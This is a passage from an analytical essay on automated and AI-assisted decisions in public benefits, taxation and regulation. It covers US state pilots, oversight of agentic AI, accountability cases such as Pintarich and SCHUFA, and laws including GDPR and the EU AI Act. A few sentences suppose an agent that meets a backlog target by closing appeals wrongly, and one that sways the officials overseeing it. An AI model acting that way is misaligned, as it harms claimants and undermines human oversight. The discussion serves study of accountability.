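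A correct result can still rest on the wrong law or an invented fact, and a test that checks only results would miss this. Lawyers at Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo, a technology site, that an invented fact that influences a referee could also undermine the claimant's later appeal in civil court. Courts reviewing such decisions usually defer to the agency's findings of fact, so an error the referee missed could be very hard to correct.

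Managers at the agency seem willing to reject a system. They abandoned a separate plan to use AI for invoices because it did not deliver the promised benefits, according to The Nevada Independent. Dropping it was easier because no staff depended on it yet.

### Drafts, questions and documents

Indiana uses a language model for work that is much easier to check. Its unemployment agency has Google's Gemini rewrite official documents in plainer language, and staff review each one before publication. WOWO's *Indiana workforce agency uses AI to simplify government documents* reports that 58 revised documents are available so far. Staff can review a standard letter once for everyone who later receives it, whereas each of Nevada's rulings needs its own review. But some of Indiana's documents have more than 100 versions, depending on the claimant's circumstances, so reviewing them can still be a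 lot of work.

Utah's unemployment agency uses Gemini earlier in the process, to question claimants. The software then gives the official who decides the claim a summary, a timeline and relevant points of law, according to *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the supplier, Novatio Solutions. The official still makes the decision, but if the shop worker told the software that she had resigned and it did not ask why, her email might never reach the file. The supplier presents the project as a success after nine weeks of development. In the same release, an agency employee says more modestly that it has the "potential" to reduce follow-up calls.

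California's health insurance marketplace goes further and lets software accept evidence. According to Google Cloud's *Covered California Partners with Google Public Sector to Use AI* (2026), another supplier's press release, applicants who upload proof of income or residence get a response in seconds, where confirmation used to take 72 hours to three weeks. A fast response surely helps someone who has uploaded the wrong payslip. The software handles the vast majority of documents and passes complex or ambiguous ones to staff. If it misreads a document with high confidence, it will not flag the document as ambiguous, so staff may never see it.

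Officials at the federal Department of Transportation want language models to draft regulations. In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that they planned to use Gemini, and quoted the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, as saying, "We want good enough." He hoped to take a rule from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, according to Undark (2026). Officials apparently believed AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing, as Ascher (2026) notes in a critical commentary.

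These ambitions do not show how well the drafts would hold up. A bad regulation would do more damage than a bad ruling in one appeal, but more people normally examine it first, including lawyers and members of the public who comment on it. Faster drafting does not give those people more time, so if the department wrote three times as many rules with the same number of lawyers, they could spend only a third as long on each draft.

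### When an agent takes many steps

An official can approve a single draft, but approval becomes much harder when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent needs 15 steps to handle an appeal, and an office receives 100 appeals a day. Approving each step would mean 1,500 approvals a day. At one minute each, that is 25 hours of work, enough to occupy three officials full time. They would also be under strong pressure to approve steps without checking them.

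The office could ask for approval only at the end of each appeal, which would reduce the number of approvals to 100. But if the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, only about 86 of the 100 appeals will be free of error. The official would have to identify the other 14 from the finished letters. Requiring approval before steps that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a payment, would help more, although the agent may already have collected the wrong facts by then.

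In *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) asked whether public bodies are ready to supervise AI agents. They interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). All six had taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about it than most of their colleagues.

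In these agencies, separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility approve digital projects and can veto them. Project teams consult these units when something changes, such as when a project starts using a new kind of data. Once a unit has approved a project, it largely stops supervising it. Officials often described their dealings with the units as adversarial, and some reduced a project's scope before submitting it for review. Only one of the six knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI in particular.

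This arrangement can work when a project changes a few times a year. But an agent may draw on a new combination of databases several times in an afternoon, and a data protection officer cannot hold a meeting about each one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of the oversight has to move to the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. Those departments are short of time and technical skills, and the interviewees said staff already see supervising imperfect software as a burden. The agent may also influence the judgement of the officials meant to oversee it, which is one reason Schmitz and colleagues keep a role for central oversight.

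The paper proposes that monitoring tools separate technical information from information about the case, because different people need each. A benefits official, for example, needs to read that the agent used the wages for March, not a list of database calls. The paper also recommends that agencies design the screens with the officials who will use them. The tools should allow for old systems and paper files, where some steps leave no digital trace, and should let a person take over when automated oversight is not enough.

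Six interviews can show how supervision breaks down but not how often. They also dealt mainly with how agencies oversee digital projects now, so they cannot show how officials would cope with an agent that handles real appeals. Encouragingly, officials who had worked in mixed teams, with the reviewers involved from the start, reported more successful projects.

### From applying a policy to proposing one

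In all the examples so far, people decide the policy and software helps to apply it or write it down. Mökander and Schroeder distinguish this kind of automation from optimisation, in which people choose the result they want and software searches for the policy that achieves it. An automated tax system applies the 30 percent rate that parliament set, while an optimising system told to reduce inequality might find that 34 percent works better.

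They explore the idea in a thought experiment about a country that agrees to use its tax system to reduce economic inequality. The software would use reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and learns which of them bring it closer to a goal. It would change taxes for some people, observe how they respond, and keep adjusting. People would still make three choices at the start:

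1. They would define the goal, perhaps as a measure of how unequally income and wealth are distributed.
2. They would decide what the software may change, such as tax rates, exemptions and credits.
3. They would decide which data it may use. It would need detailed records of how individuals and groups respond, since national averages would not be enough.

The first choice is easy to get wrong, because the software gives no weight to anything outside the goal and its constraints. For two people with incomes of £20,000 and £60,000, the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0.25. If a new tax left both with £15,000, the coefficient would fall to 0, meaning perfect equality, although both would be poorer. Mökander and Schroeder therefore note that the goal needs some constraint to prevent levelling down, such as priority for the worst off.

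The thought experiment describes a system that no government runs, and it is not a recommendation that one should. The closest study discussed alongside it, *The AI Economist* by Zheng and colleagues (2022), tested tax policies on simulated taxpayers to inform human decisions. In the thought experiment, the software also puts each change into effect.

Their main objection is that such a system would be troubling even if it worked. It would put one value above others that citizens care about, such as individual freedom, and treat taxpayers as experimental subjects. It might also change what people want. If the software learns how to make voters more willing to accept a tax, it affects the goals that voters are supposed to set for it.

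One democratic argument for optimising taxes is that a government has to state exactly what it is trying to achieve, which citizens can then debate. Ordinary tax laws often mix several aims without ranking them. But knowing the goal isn't enough to know the tax rate. If the rate can change every month, members of parliament would formally control the goal but have very little practical opportunity to reject a particular change.

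### Choices that people no longer review

The table separates plans from systems in use and shows which choices people still review.

| System | Status | What people review | What they may not review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana's plain-language documents (WOWO) | In use | Each document before publication | Probably little |
| Utah's questions to claimants (Novatio Solutions) | In use, according to the supplier | The summary and the claim | Questions the software did not ask |
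| California's document checks (Google Cloud) | In use, according to the supplier | Complex or ambiguous documents | Documents the software treats as clear |
| Nevada's appeal rulings (The Nevada Independent) | In tests in March 2026 | Each draft ruling | Documents the referee does not reread |
| Federal transport rules (ProPublica) | Planned in January 2026 | Draft rules before adoption | Depends on the time reviewers have |
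| Tax optimisation (Mökander and Schroeder) | Thought experiment | The goal, the permitted changes and the data | Individual changes to taxes |

All of these systems, including the imagined one that sets taxes, act on human instructions. Somebody chose the task, connected the data and decided when a person would look at the result. The term "agent" describes how a program carries out a task, and does not show that it has full machine agency. An agent told to clear a backlog might close every appeal with a missing document, which its managers never intended. It would still be following an instruction, though badly, and a human office with the same target might well do the same.

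In systems already in use, most unreviewed choices concern the facts of a case. A referee cannot reconsider a cut in working hours if the software did not prompt for it and nobody put the email in the file.

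## Who answers for a decision no official made?

When software both establishes the facts of a claim and decides it, the claimant can still appeal, but it may be much harder to find anyone who can explain the decision.

Suppose a man with a back injury claims a disability benefit that requires 12 points. On good days he can walk 50 metres, and on bad days he can't. A caseworker interviews him and enters his answers, the software gives him 8 points, and the agency sends a refusal that no official has read. Under the regulations, people who cannot walk 50 metres get another 4 points, but the regulations don't mention conditions that vary. The software gives those 4 points only to people who can never walk that far.

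### Five people and one refusal

At least five people contributed to this refusal.

| | What they decided | What they could explain | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | That 12 points are required | The purpose of the benefit | The regulations |
| Agency manager | To buy the software and send refusals unread | The contract | Whether an official reads refusals |
| Designer | That only permanent problems count | The choice that cost him 4 points | The specification, if the manager agrees |
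| Supplier | How to write the code | How the code works, if the contract allows it | The code, usually for a fee |
| Caseworker | Which answers to enter | The interview | Her own entries |

Accountability requires someone who has to answer, information about what they did, a chance to question them, a body that can judge them, and consequences. Formally, the man has someone to answer him, because the refusal is legally the agency's and the minister answers to parliament for the agency. But he lacks information, because his file contains his answers and his score but not why the designer ignored bad days. Questioning doesn't help much either, because if he appeals, the agency will send an official who did not make that choice, and the designer and the supplier will probably not attend.

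A tribunal can still judge his claim, since it can read the regulations and decide that he deserves the points. But its decision usually changes only his own payment, and the software's designer may never hear about the appeal. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 1,000 people £60 a week, and 80 of them appeal and win. The agency pays those 80 people £4,800 a week and keeps the £55,200 a week it owes the other 920.

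A caseworker who decided the whole claim herself could have made the same mistake, but the tribunal could have asked her why.

### The nearest person takes the blame

If the case reached a newspaper, the agency might well blame the caseworker, who recorded that the man could walk 50 metres. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame whoever was closest to a machine when it fails, even if that person had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

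One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought the system had too much. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had also known about clogged pipes for weeks and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

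Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had operated it, but the manufacturer took the blame in the press and in lawsuits. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. The technicians also could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Operators are more likely to be blamed when a failure becomes public at once and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

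This fits the caseworker only partly. She could have entered something different, but failures in benefit software tend to emerge over years, as the Therac-25's did. Elish also studied how Americans perceive blame after accidents, and left legal liability aside. In Robodebt and Horizon, benefit recipients and subpostmasters were blamed first, and inquiries later criticised senior officials. So in public administration, the nearest person is often the citizen. Elish's idea can cover this, because she describes a similar case. Google attributed almost all of its self-driving cars' accidents to human drivers, though she suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that other people on the road did not expect.

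### Gaps that somebody designed

Schmitz and Bryson are concerned about gaps in responsibility that people fail to notice because they treat the software as if it were responsible. They call such a gap an "ethics sink". An official who tells someone "the computer refused you" has created a small one.

They attribute such gaps to how people design the software and the institution around it, not to AI itself. In the example, the manager could have put a named official in charge of each rule and required the supplier to let tribunals see the specification. The man's difficulty in finding someone to question has little to do with the software's complexity.

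One objection is that often nobody decided anything. The papers on Universal Credit contained no sign that anyone had told the minister what early paydays would do to Danielle Johnson's benefit. Schmitz and Bryson would probably answer that failing to think about responsibility is also a failure of design, since they want people to regard any institution that allows ethics sinks as negligent. That seems fair for a large agency with lawyers and years to prepare, but a court would still have to work out which of twenty people was negligent.

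They propose three requirements:

1. Keep clear and just lines of accountability that end with people. Whoever is responsible must have some discretion as well as something to lose. A person in a moral crumple zone has only something to lose.
2. Make sure that people can verify that the software works correctly where the agency uses it.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not weaken the agency's legitimacy, which comes from faithfully carrying out legislation, or its stewardship, meaning its care for the state's ability to function over the long term.

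Australia's aged-care service has had to use the Integrated Assessment Tool since November 2025. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, human assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool determines the level of funding. Many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had got worse were put in a lower category, and the assessors could not override the result. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. That figure does not show how many assessments were wrong, and a complaint rate cannot be calculated from it without the total number of assessments.

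The assessors could be disciplined for bad work but had no discretion over the result, so they do not meet the first requirement. They could partly meet the second, because an assessor who sees a frailer person get less help has good reason to suspect a fault, but to confirm it she would need to know how the tool weighs the answers. The third is a question for managers and legislators. Yet Schmitz and Bryson argue that stewardship depends partly on having many officials with different moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. An assessor who only collects data has less opportunity to do either.

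They also describe an old bargain in public service, in which officials accept limits on their discretion and in return bear little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. An agency breaks this bargain if it removes an official's discretion and then holds her responsible for the result.

### The letter that was not a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held that the tax office was not bound by its own letter because nobody had made the decision it stated.

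Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years. His account showed a debt of about A$1.16 million, including some A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to Pintarich, an official typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that went out without the official reading it. The letter stated that the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included interest. Pintarich's bank lent him money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The office later told him that it had issued the letter in error and agreed to cancel only a small part of the interest.

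All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. But two held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had not reached a conclusion. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to cancel so much interest, and had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the request. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a case was unlikely to arise very often.

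Justice Kerr disagreed on both points. He would have asked whether sending the letter was within the agency's normal practice and whether it would be "understood by the world at large as being a decision". Otherwise an agency could disown a letter by saying its official had meant something else. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare, because government departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions.

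Kerr's test seems better suited to an office that sends letters from hundreds of templates. The recipient can read the letter but cannot know what an official was thinking. The majority's concern is also reasonable, since a programming fault could otherwise cancel millions in tax that no one meant to cancel. An agency could deal with that by correcting obvious errors before anyone borrows money because of them.

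Pintarich tried to take the case to the High Court but failed, as Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* reports. The title of *‘It is a bad look’*, an article on the case, comes from a senior tax official's description of the office's conduct. *Deliberation and automation* argues for a flexible and modern interpretation of the word "decision".

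The ruling could cause trouble for a person refused a benefit by software. If no official considered the claim, the agency might argue that there was no decision to review, while the claimant could reply that the agency still owed him a decision. The majority left some room by accepting that their definition might not apply to every issue and by distinguishing earlier cases about whether a person had a right to a review.

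A legislature can avoid the problem by stating that a computer's decision counts as the agency's. Kerr cited an Australian law on business names that does this. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the minister's decisions on benefits if an official is responsible for its operation. *A Tale of Two Automated States* (2023) starts from the view that legal systems have so far coped relatively well with public authorities' computers. Provisions like these may be part of the reason. They make somebody answerable for the decision to refuse the man, but they don't require that person to know why the software refused him.

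### How much human involvement is enough?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit clearly has such effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public bodies mostly rely on the last exception, so Article 22 does not ban automated refusals.

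Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an administration could avoid it by having an official click "accept" on every result. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the person reviewing the result must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that lenders used to judge whether customers would repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, SCHUFA told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

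The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer would have no effective protection, because SCHUFA would say it had not decided anything and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The man with the back injury is in nearly the same position, since his caseworker has no explanation to give him and the supplier has no duty to provide one.

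On that reasoning, an agency's override rate can have legal consequences. Polish job centre clerks rejected fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's profiles, which seems to count as drawing strongly on them. But SCHUFA was about a private firm that sold scores to other firms, and a court might treat a tool that a government runs for itself differently. The judgment also doesn't set a percentage, and an override rate alone can't establish whether a clerk took a real part in the decisions, because a clerk who reads every file carefully may agree with the software 99 times in 100, and one who doesn't may override a result at random.

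In February 2025 the court ruled on how much explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be.

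For the man with the back injury, such an explanation could be a single sentence saying he would have received 4 more points, and therefore the benefit, if he had been unable to walk 50 metres on any day. He would then know what to argue about. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

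### American courts and the right to reasons

American claimants rely on the constitutional right to due process, which limits how a government may take away something a person is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. The state must notify them of its reasons and let them challenge the evidence. The person who decides must be impartial and give reasons based on the law and the evidence at the hearing.

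In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court applied due process to a formula that Idaho used to set care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose how the formula worked, calling it a trade secret. The state had also discarded much of the data it had collected to build the formula. The court found the formula too unreliable to satisfy due process and also faulted the process for contesting budgets.

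The best-known Arkansas ruling rests on a different ground. The state had begun using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed, and many people lost hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order that stopped the state from using the algorithm on the people who had sued, because the state had probably failed to give the public the proper notice that rulemaking law requires. The litigation also revealed that the supplier's version of the algorithm did not account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy.

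In both states, the lawsuits forced officials to produce information they had not given to the people affected, or did not have themselves. This was a success for accountability, though it took lawyers and years of work. The courts also judged the state as a whole, without needing to find out which analyst had made a mistake.

Both formulas were simple enough for an expert to examine. In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) explains why machine learning is harder to fit into American administrative law, under which agencies are expected to judge people individually by announced criteria and give intelligible reasons. A model might find that the fruit people buy for breakfast predicts which shoes they like. A shop can use that without knowing why it works, but a court would be unlikely to accept a similar correlation as a reason for refusing a benefit. Bell also notes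 that courts generally defer to agencies, so a claimant may have to show that a decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence, not just that it was wrong.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also covers software that only helps an official decide. It treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. AI that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task is exempt from this category unless it profiles people.

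The supplier must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The public body that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using the system. It must tell people that it uses the system in decisions about them, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

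None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to benefit systems, and the later one to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

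Like the American inventory, the Act will not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to such software, because it depends on whether a person took part in the decision, not on the type of software. The man with the back injury was refused by a points system that people wrote, so he would have to rely on the GDPR.

### Britain, Australia and New Zealand

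Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union but later relaxed Article 22's general restriction on automated decisions. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally permitted them, subject to safeguards. An agency must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health data, as most decisions on disability benefit would.

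The Act does clarify that a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so a click on "accept" should not be enough. But the minister can make regulations, with Parliament's approval, about what counts as meaningful. A government that runs the largest benefit systems in the country can therefore propose how much human attention those systems need. The safeguards also come after the decision and help only people who ask, who were 80 out of 1,000 in the earlier example.

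Australia has no general law on automated decisions in government, although the Robodebt royal commission called for one in July 2023. *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), from the Attorney-General's Department, summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In 2026 the government again asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, iTnews reports. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. The bill would make transparency, human oversight and rights of review mandatory across federal services, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*.

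A narrower duty starts on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by Australia's privacy law must describe their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). This gives the public some information about which systems exist, but a general statement would not tell the man why he got 8 points.

Two bills would take Australia in opposite directions. One would make the aged-care tool support assessors' judgement instead of replacing it. The Senate passed it, but by July the lower house had not. The other, a government bill on disability insurance, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. The reference to a state of mind reads almost like a response to *Pintarich*, since the law would then recognise a decision made without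 a human mental process. Edward Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned in a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews that automated decisions would become harder to review.

Bills like this one get extra scrutiny from Australian Senate committees. *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision making* (2026), from OPC, the office that drafts Australian federal laws, explains that the committees check whether a computer would make discretionary decisions. They also check whether it might apply fixed criteria where the law calls for a judgement on the merits of each case.

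New Zealand has so far set the same limit as German law. In May 2026 its parliament passed a law that allows more automation of welfare, but only for straightforward decisions that need no discretion, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026). This limit is sensible if officials can recognise which decisions are straightforward, which can be hard. Whether a man can walk 50 metres looked like a simple yes/no question, but his bad days complicated the answer.

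| | Decisions covered | Role of a human | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Needed unless an exception applies | In force |
| EU AI Act | Benefit decisions that use AI, even if an official decides | Trained overseers who can reverse or stop the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes if the person asks | In force |
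| Australia | Depends on each law | Depends on each law | General framework still planned |
| New Zealand, welfare | Straightforward, without discretion | Makes the discretionary decisions | Passed in May 2026 |

### Can software be easier to hold to account?

Some scholars, most prominently the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese, think these laws put too much weight on the absence of an official. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai point out that human administration has well-documented errors and biases, and advise agencies to ask whether an AI tool would do better than the current arrangement. Coglianese's *Administrative Law in the Automated State* argues that algorithms might even prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions". In *Law and Empathy in the Automated State*, he accepts that an automated government might be less empathetic, but warns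 against exaggerating how much empathy people get from officials now.

Software can be easier to audit than caseworkers. Suppose 500 caseworkers decide disability claims by hand, and each has her own way of treating conditions that vary from day to day. An auditor who read 20 files from each, at two hours a file, would need 20,000 hours, and many files would not contain the reason for the decision. With software, the auditor can enter the same invented claimant twice, once with some bad days and once with only bad days, and see the 4-point difference within minutes. She can also change only the claimant's sex or postcode and check whether the result changes, whereas a caseworker would notice being given nearly identical claims.

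Software can make officials easier to check. Bell describes a program called Insight at the Social Security Administration, which handles American disability benefits. Insight alerts the people who write decisions to errors in their drafts, such as citations of regulations that do not exist. It also shows the agency which judges decide very differently from their colleagues, and which mistakes are common enough to suggest that a policy is unclear.

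But Bell adds that an agency's leaders would then depend on the data specialists who choose and adjust the algorithm, and that leaders without technical training may feel even less able to supervise these specialists than the officials they replaced. Being able to test software also helps only people who have access to it, and the subpostmasters did not have access.

So the argument holds only if the agency keeps the right records and lets claimants and tribunals use them. For the man's refusal, it would need to keep:

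- the version of the software that decided his claim, with the legal basis for each rule and the name of the official who approved it;
- the data it used, where they came from, and what they were on the day of the decision, even if somebody corrected them later;
- the rules that produced his score, including the one that denied him 4 points;
- what any official saw, whether she had permission to change the result, and what she did;
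- later complaints, appeals and corrections that involved the same rule.

For language models and agents, the agency would have to keep more records, including the instructions, the documents supplied, the model's version and settings, and both the draft and the final decision. For an agent, it would also have to log every step the agent took and every record the agent fetched. An auditor may need to reconstruct a decision years later, and because a model's answers can vary, the log may be the only evidence. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for that. Under Robodebt, for example, people received letters asking about their earnings from five or six years before.

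Keeping these logs costs money and creates a privacy risk, because they would contain health records and bank details. An agency could reasonably keep less about a decision to pay someone in full than about a refusal. But a log that links each claim to the rules used to decide it would let the agency find other people affected by the same error, which caseworkers' files never did. If a tribunal found that the software had ignored a claimant's bad days, the agency could search for everyone refused under the same rule, including the 920 people who never appealed.

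## Which safeguards restore control, and do they work?

Good records of a decision help only if someone reads them and has the power to act on them. In 2002, Bovens and Zouridis argued that system designers in effect write law when they turn it into software, so parliament should be able to check and correct the result. They proposed a review before an agency automated new rules, to identify the political choices its designers would face. Large agencies would also report each year on their software and its links to other systems. Members of parliament knew little about computers, so the national audit office or a new authority could inspect the systems for them.

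Other proposals were for people whose circumstances did not fit the rules. A hardship clause would let an official depart from a rule when the result was plainly unjust, and citizens could ask a member of staff to look at their case. Panels of citizens would help agencies find where the software regularly went wrong. Agencies would also publish their decision trees online, so that people could check their own results and challenge them in court. An administrative court had already rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student grants software.

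Sixteen years later, Bovens and Zouridis returned to the question with Van Eck in *Algoritmische rechtstoepassing in de democratische rechtsstaat* ("Algorithmic application of law in the democratic constitutional state", 2018). They concluded that the controls of the street-level era were no longer enough. Superiors had once signed each decision, but managers now checked mainly how many cases the system completed. Judges still reviewed individual decisions, but agencies hardly accounted to anyone for how they had turned the law into code.

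### Public registers

A register lists the software a government uses and explains what the software is for. It should help people, especially those outside the agency, understand how a result came about.

The Netherlands launched its register in early 2022. By September 2025 it contained 1,000 algorithms, up from 675 on 1 January, according to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025), the Dutch interior ministry. Nobody knows what share of all government algorithms this is. The Algemene Rekenkamer, the national audit office, considers it crucial to know where the government uses AI. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems at 70 government bodies, and only about 5 percent were in the register. Ministries later promised to add all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. The interior ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being, but asked government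 auditors to check whether the entries were accurate and complete. VWS (2025), the health ministry, noted that registration would add to the administrative burden.

Britain's equivalent is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to publish a record of each tool. The government introduced it in 2021 and has since made it mandatory for central departments and many other national bodies. By April 2026 there were 125 published records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website. The article reports that departments met a target of publishing records for all "identified" tools within the standard's scope by the end of 2025. The target excluded the public bodies attached to departments, and departments could meet it without publishing records for tools that nobody had identified. Counting those unidentified tools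 would require an independent audit.

A register's coverage also depends on what counts as a tool. The British government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines an algorithmic tool as something that uses "complex algorithms" to support or solve a specific problem. Like the American inventory, the British register could therefore miss programs as simple as Robodebt's income averaging.

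Publishing information does not guarantee that anyone can use it. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported that many were difficult to find or not very informative.

One reason may be that agencies don't know who their readers are. For *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a doctoral dissertation on how public bodies design software, Nouws (2026) followed a group of Dutch public organisations that developed a standard for registers. The organisations struggled to agree on whom a register was for. A citizen who wants to challenge a decision needs to know how the software affected her case, while a manager may only want a list of the agency's systems. Some officials also feared that publication would cause unnecessary fuss. But the standard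 covered a system's purpose and legal basis as well as its technology, so designers could use it as a checklist.

A good register might have alerted journalists to Robodebt sooner, but the scheme might not have ended any sooner, because the government continued it despite years of public criticism.

### Impact assessments

An impact assessment requires an agency to consider whom a system could harm before using it. Ministers and managers can then change the rules or the design while changes are still easy to make.

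Since April 2020, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has made this compulsory for new federal systems that make decisions about people or help officials make them. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system, and the resulting score puts it in one of four impact levels. The agency must publish the result. Above the lowest level, an expert must review the system. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, and the agency needs a plan for continuing its work if the system is unavailable.

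The third level starts just above half of the maximum score, and each team assesses its own project. Even an honest team whose system scores 52 percent therefore has a good reason to revisit its answers, because at 49 percent it could let the software decide alone.

Compliance seems to have been patchy. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden published a list of about 300 automated tools, nearly all of them federal, when the government had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. There were fewer breaches than this gap suggests, because many of the tools did not make decisions about individuals or were older than the directive. Still, the public could not have learned about most of the tools from the official assessments.

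An experiment by Nouws suggests why self-assessment may miss problems. In a simulation, local politicians and public servants in a Dutch municipality designed a system for paying an energy allowance. The politicians set goals and limits, and the public servants drew up three designs. They then checked the designs for signs of arbitrary treatment, such as decisions that citizens could not contest, and found none. They later saw no reason to revise their preferred design when given the chance. They also trusted the objection procedure to catch any mistakes, although they had not worked out in detail how it would work.

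The exercise did help in other ways. A map of the whole system, covering people and rules as well as software, helped the public servants understand one another's choices. The politicians recognised their own goals in the designs, but one did not feel confident enough to choose between the designs. The simulation involved only one municipality, and because it had no real consequences, participants may have taken less care than they would with a real allowance. The result is still a reason to have someone other than the designers look for the faults.

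### Published decision rules

If an agency publishes the rules in its software, lawyers and citizens can compare them with the statute. Van Eck and colleagues also want to give these rules legal status, at least the status of policy rules, which state how Dutch agencies will use their powers. An agency that applies a policy rule must consider whether the case calls for an exception. An advisory body such as the Council of State could also review the software's rules before the agency used them, and the agency would have to explain its interpretation of the law.

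Dutch courts have already forced some disclosure. A program called AERIUS helps officials decide whether to permit activities that release nitrogen, such as keeping more livestock. In 2017 the Council of State, acting as a court, ruled that AERIUS must not be a "black box" to citizens or judges. The government had to fully disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind its decisions in time for people to challenge them. The court found the decisions defective because the government had not explained the disputed points well enough. In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same principle to software that values homes for tax. It reasoned that citizens and the agency would not be on an equal footing in court without that information.

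A Dutch minister objected that publishing decision rules would create extra work and add little to transparency. He would have a point if agencies published only their source code, which few people could read. Van Eck and colleagues agree that code is not enough, and want agencies to explain in plain language how they interpret the law, which facts they use and where those facts came from.

Disclosure works best when someone has the money and motive to study what the agency discloses. A farmer who wants a bigger herd may hire an expert to examine AERIUS, but someone who has lost £30 of benefit probably won't. Published rules would help such claimants mainly if an advice centre read them on behalf of many claimants.

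### Independent audits

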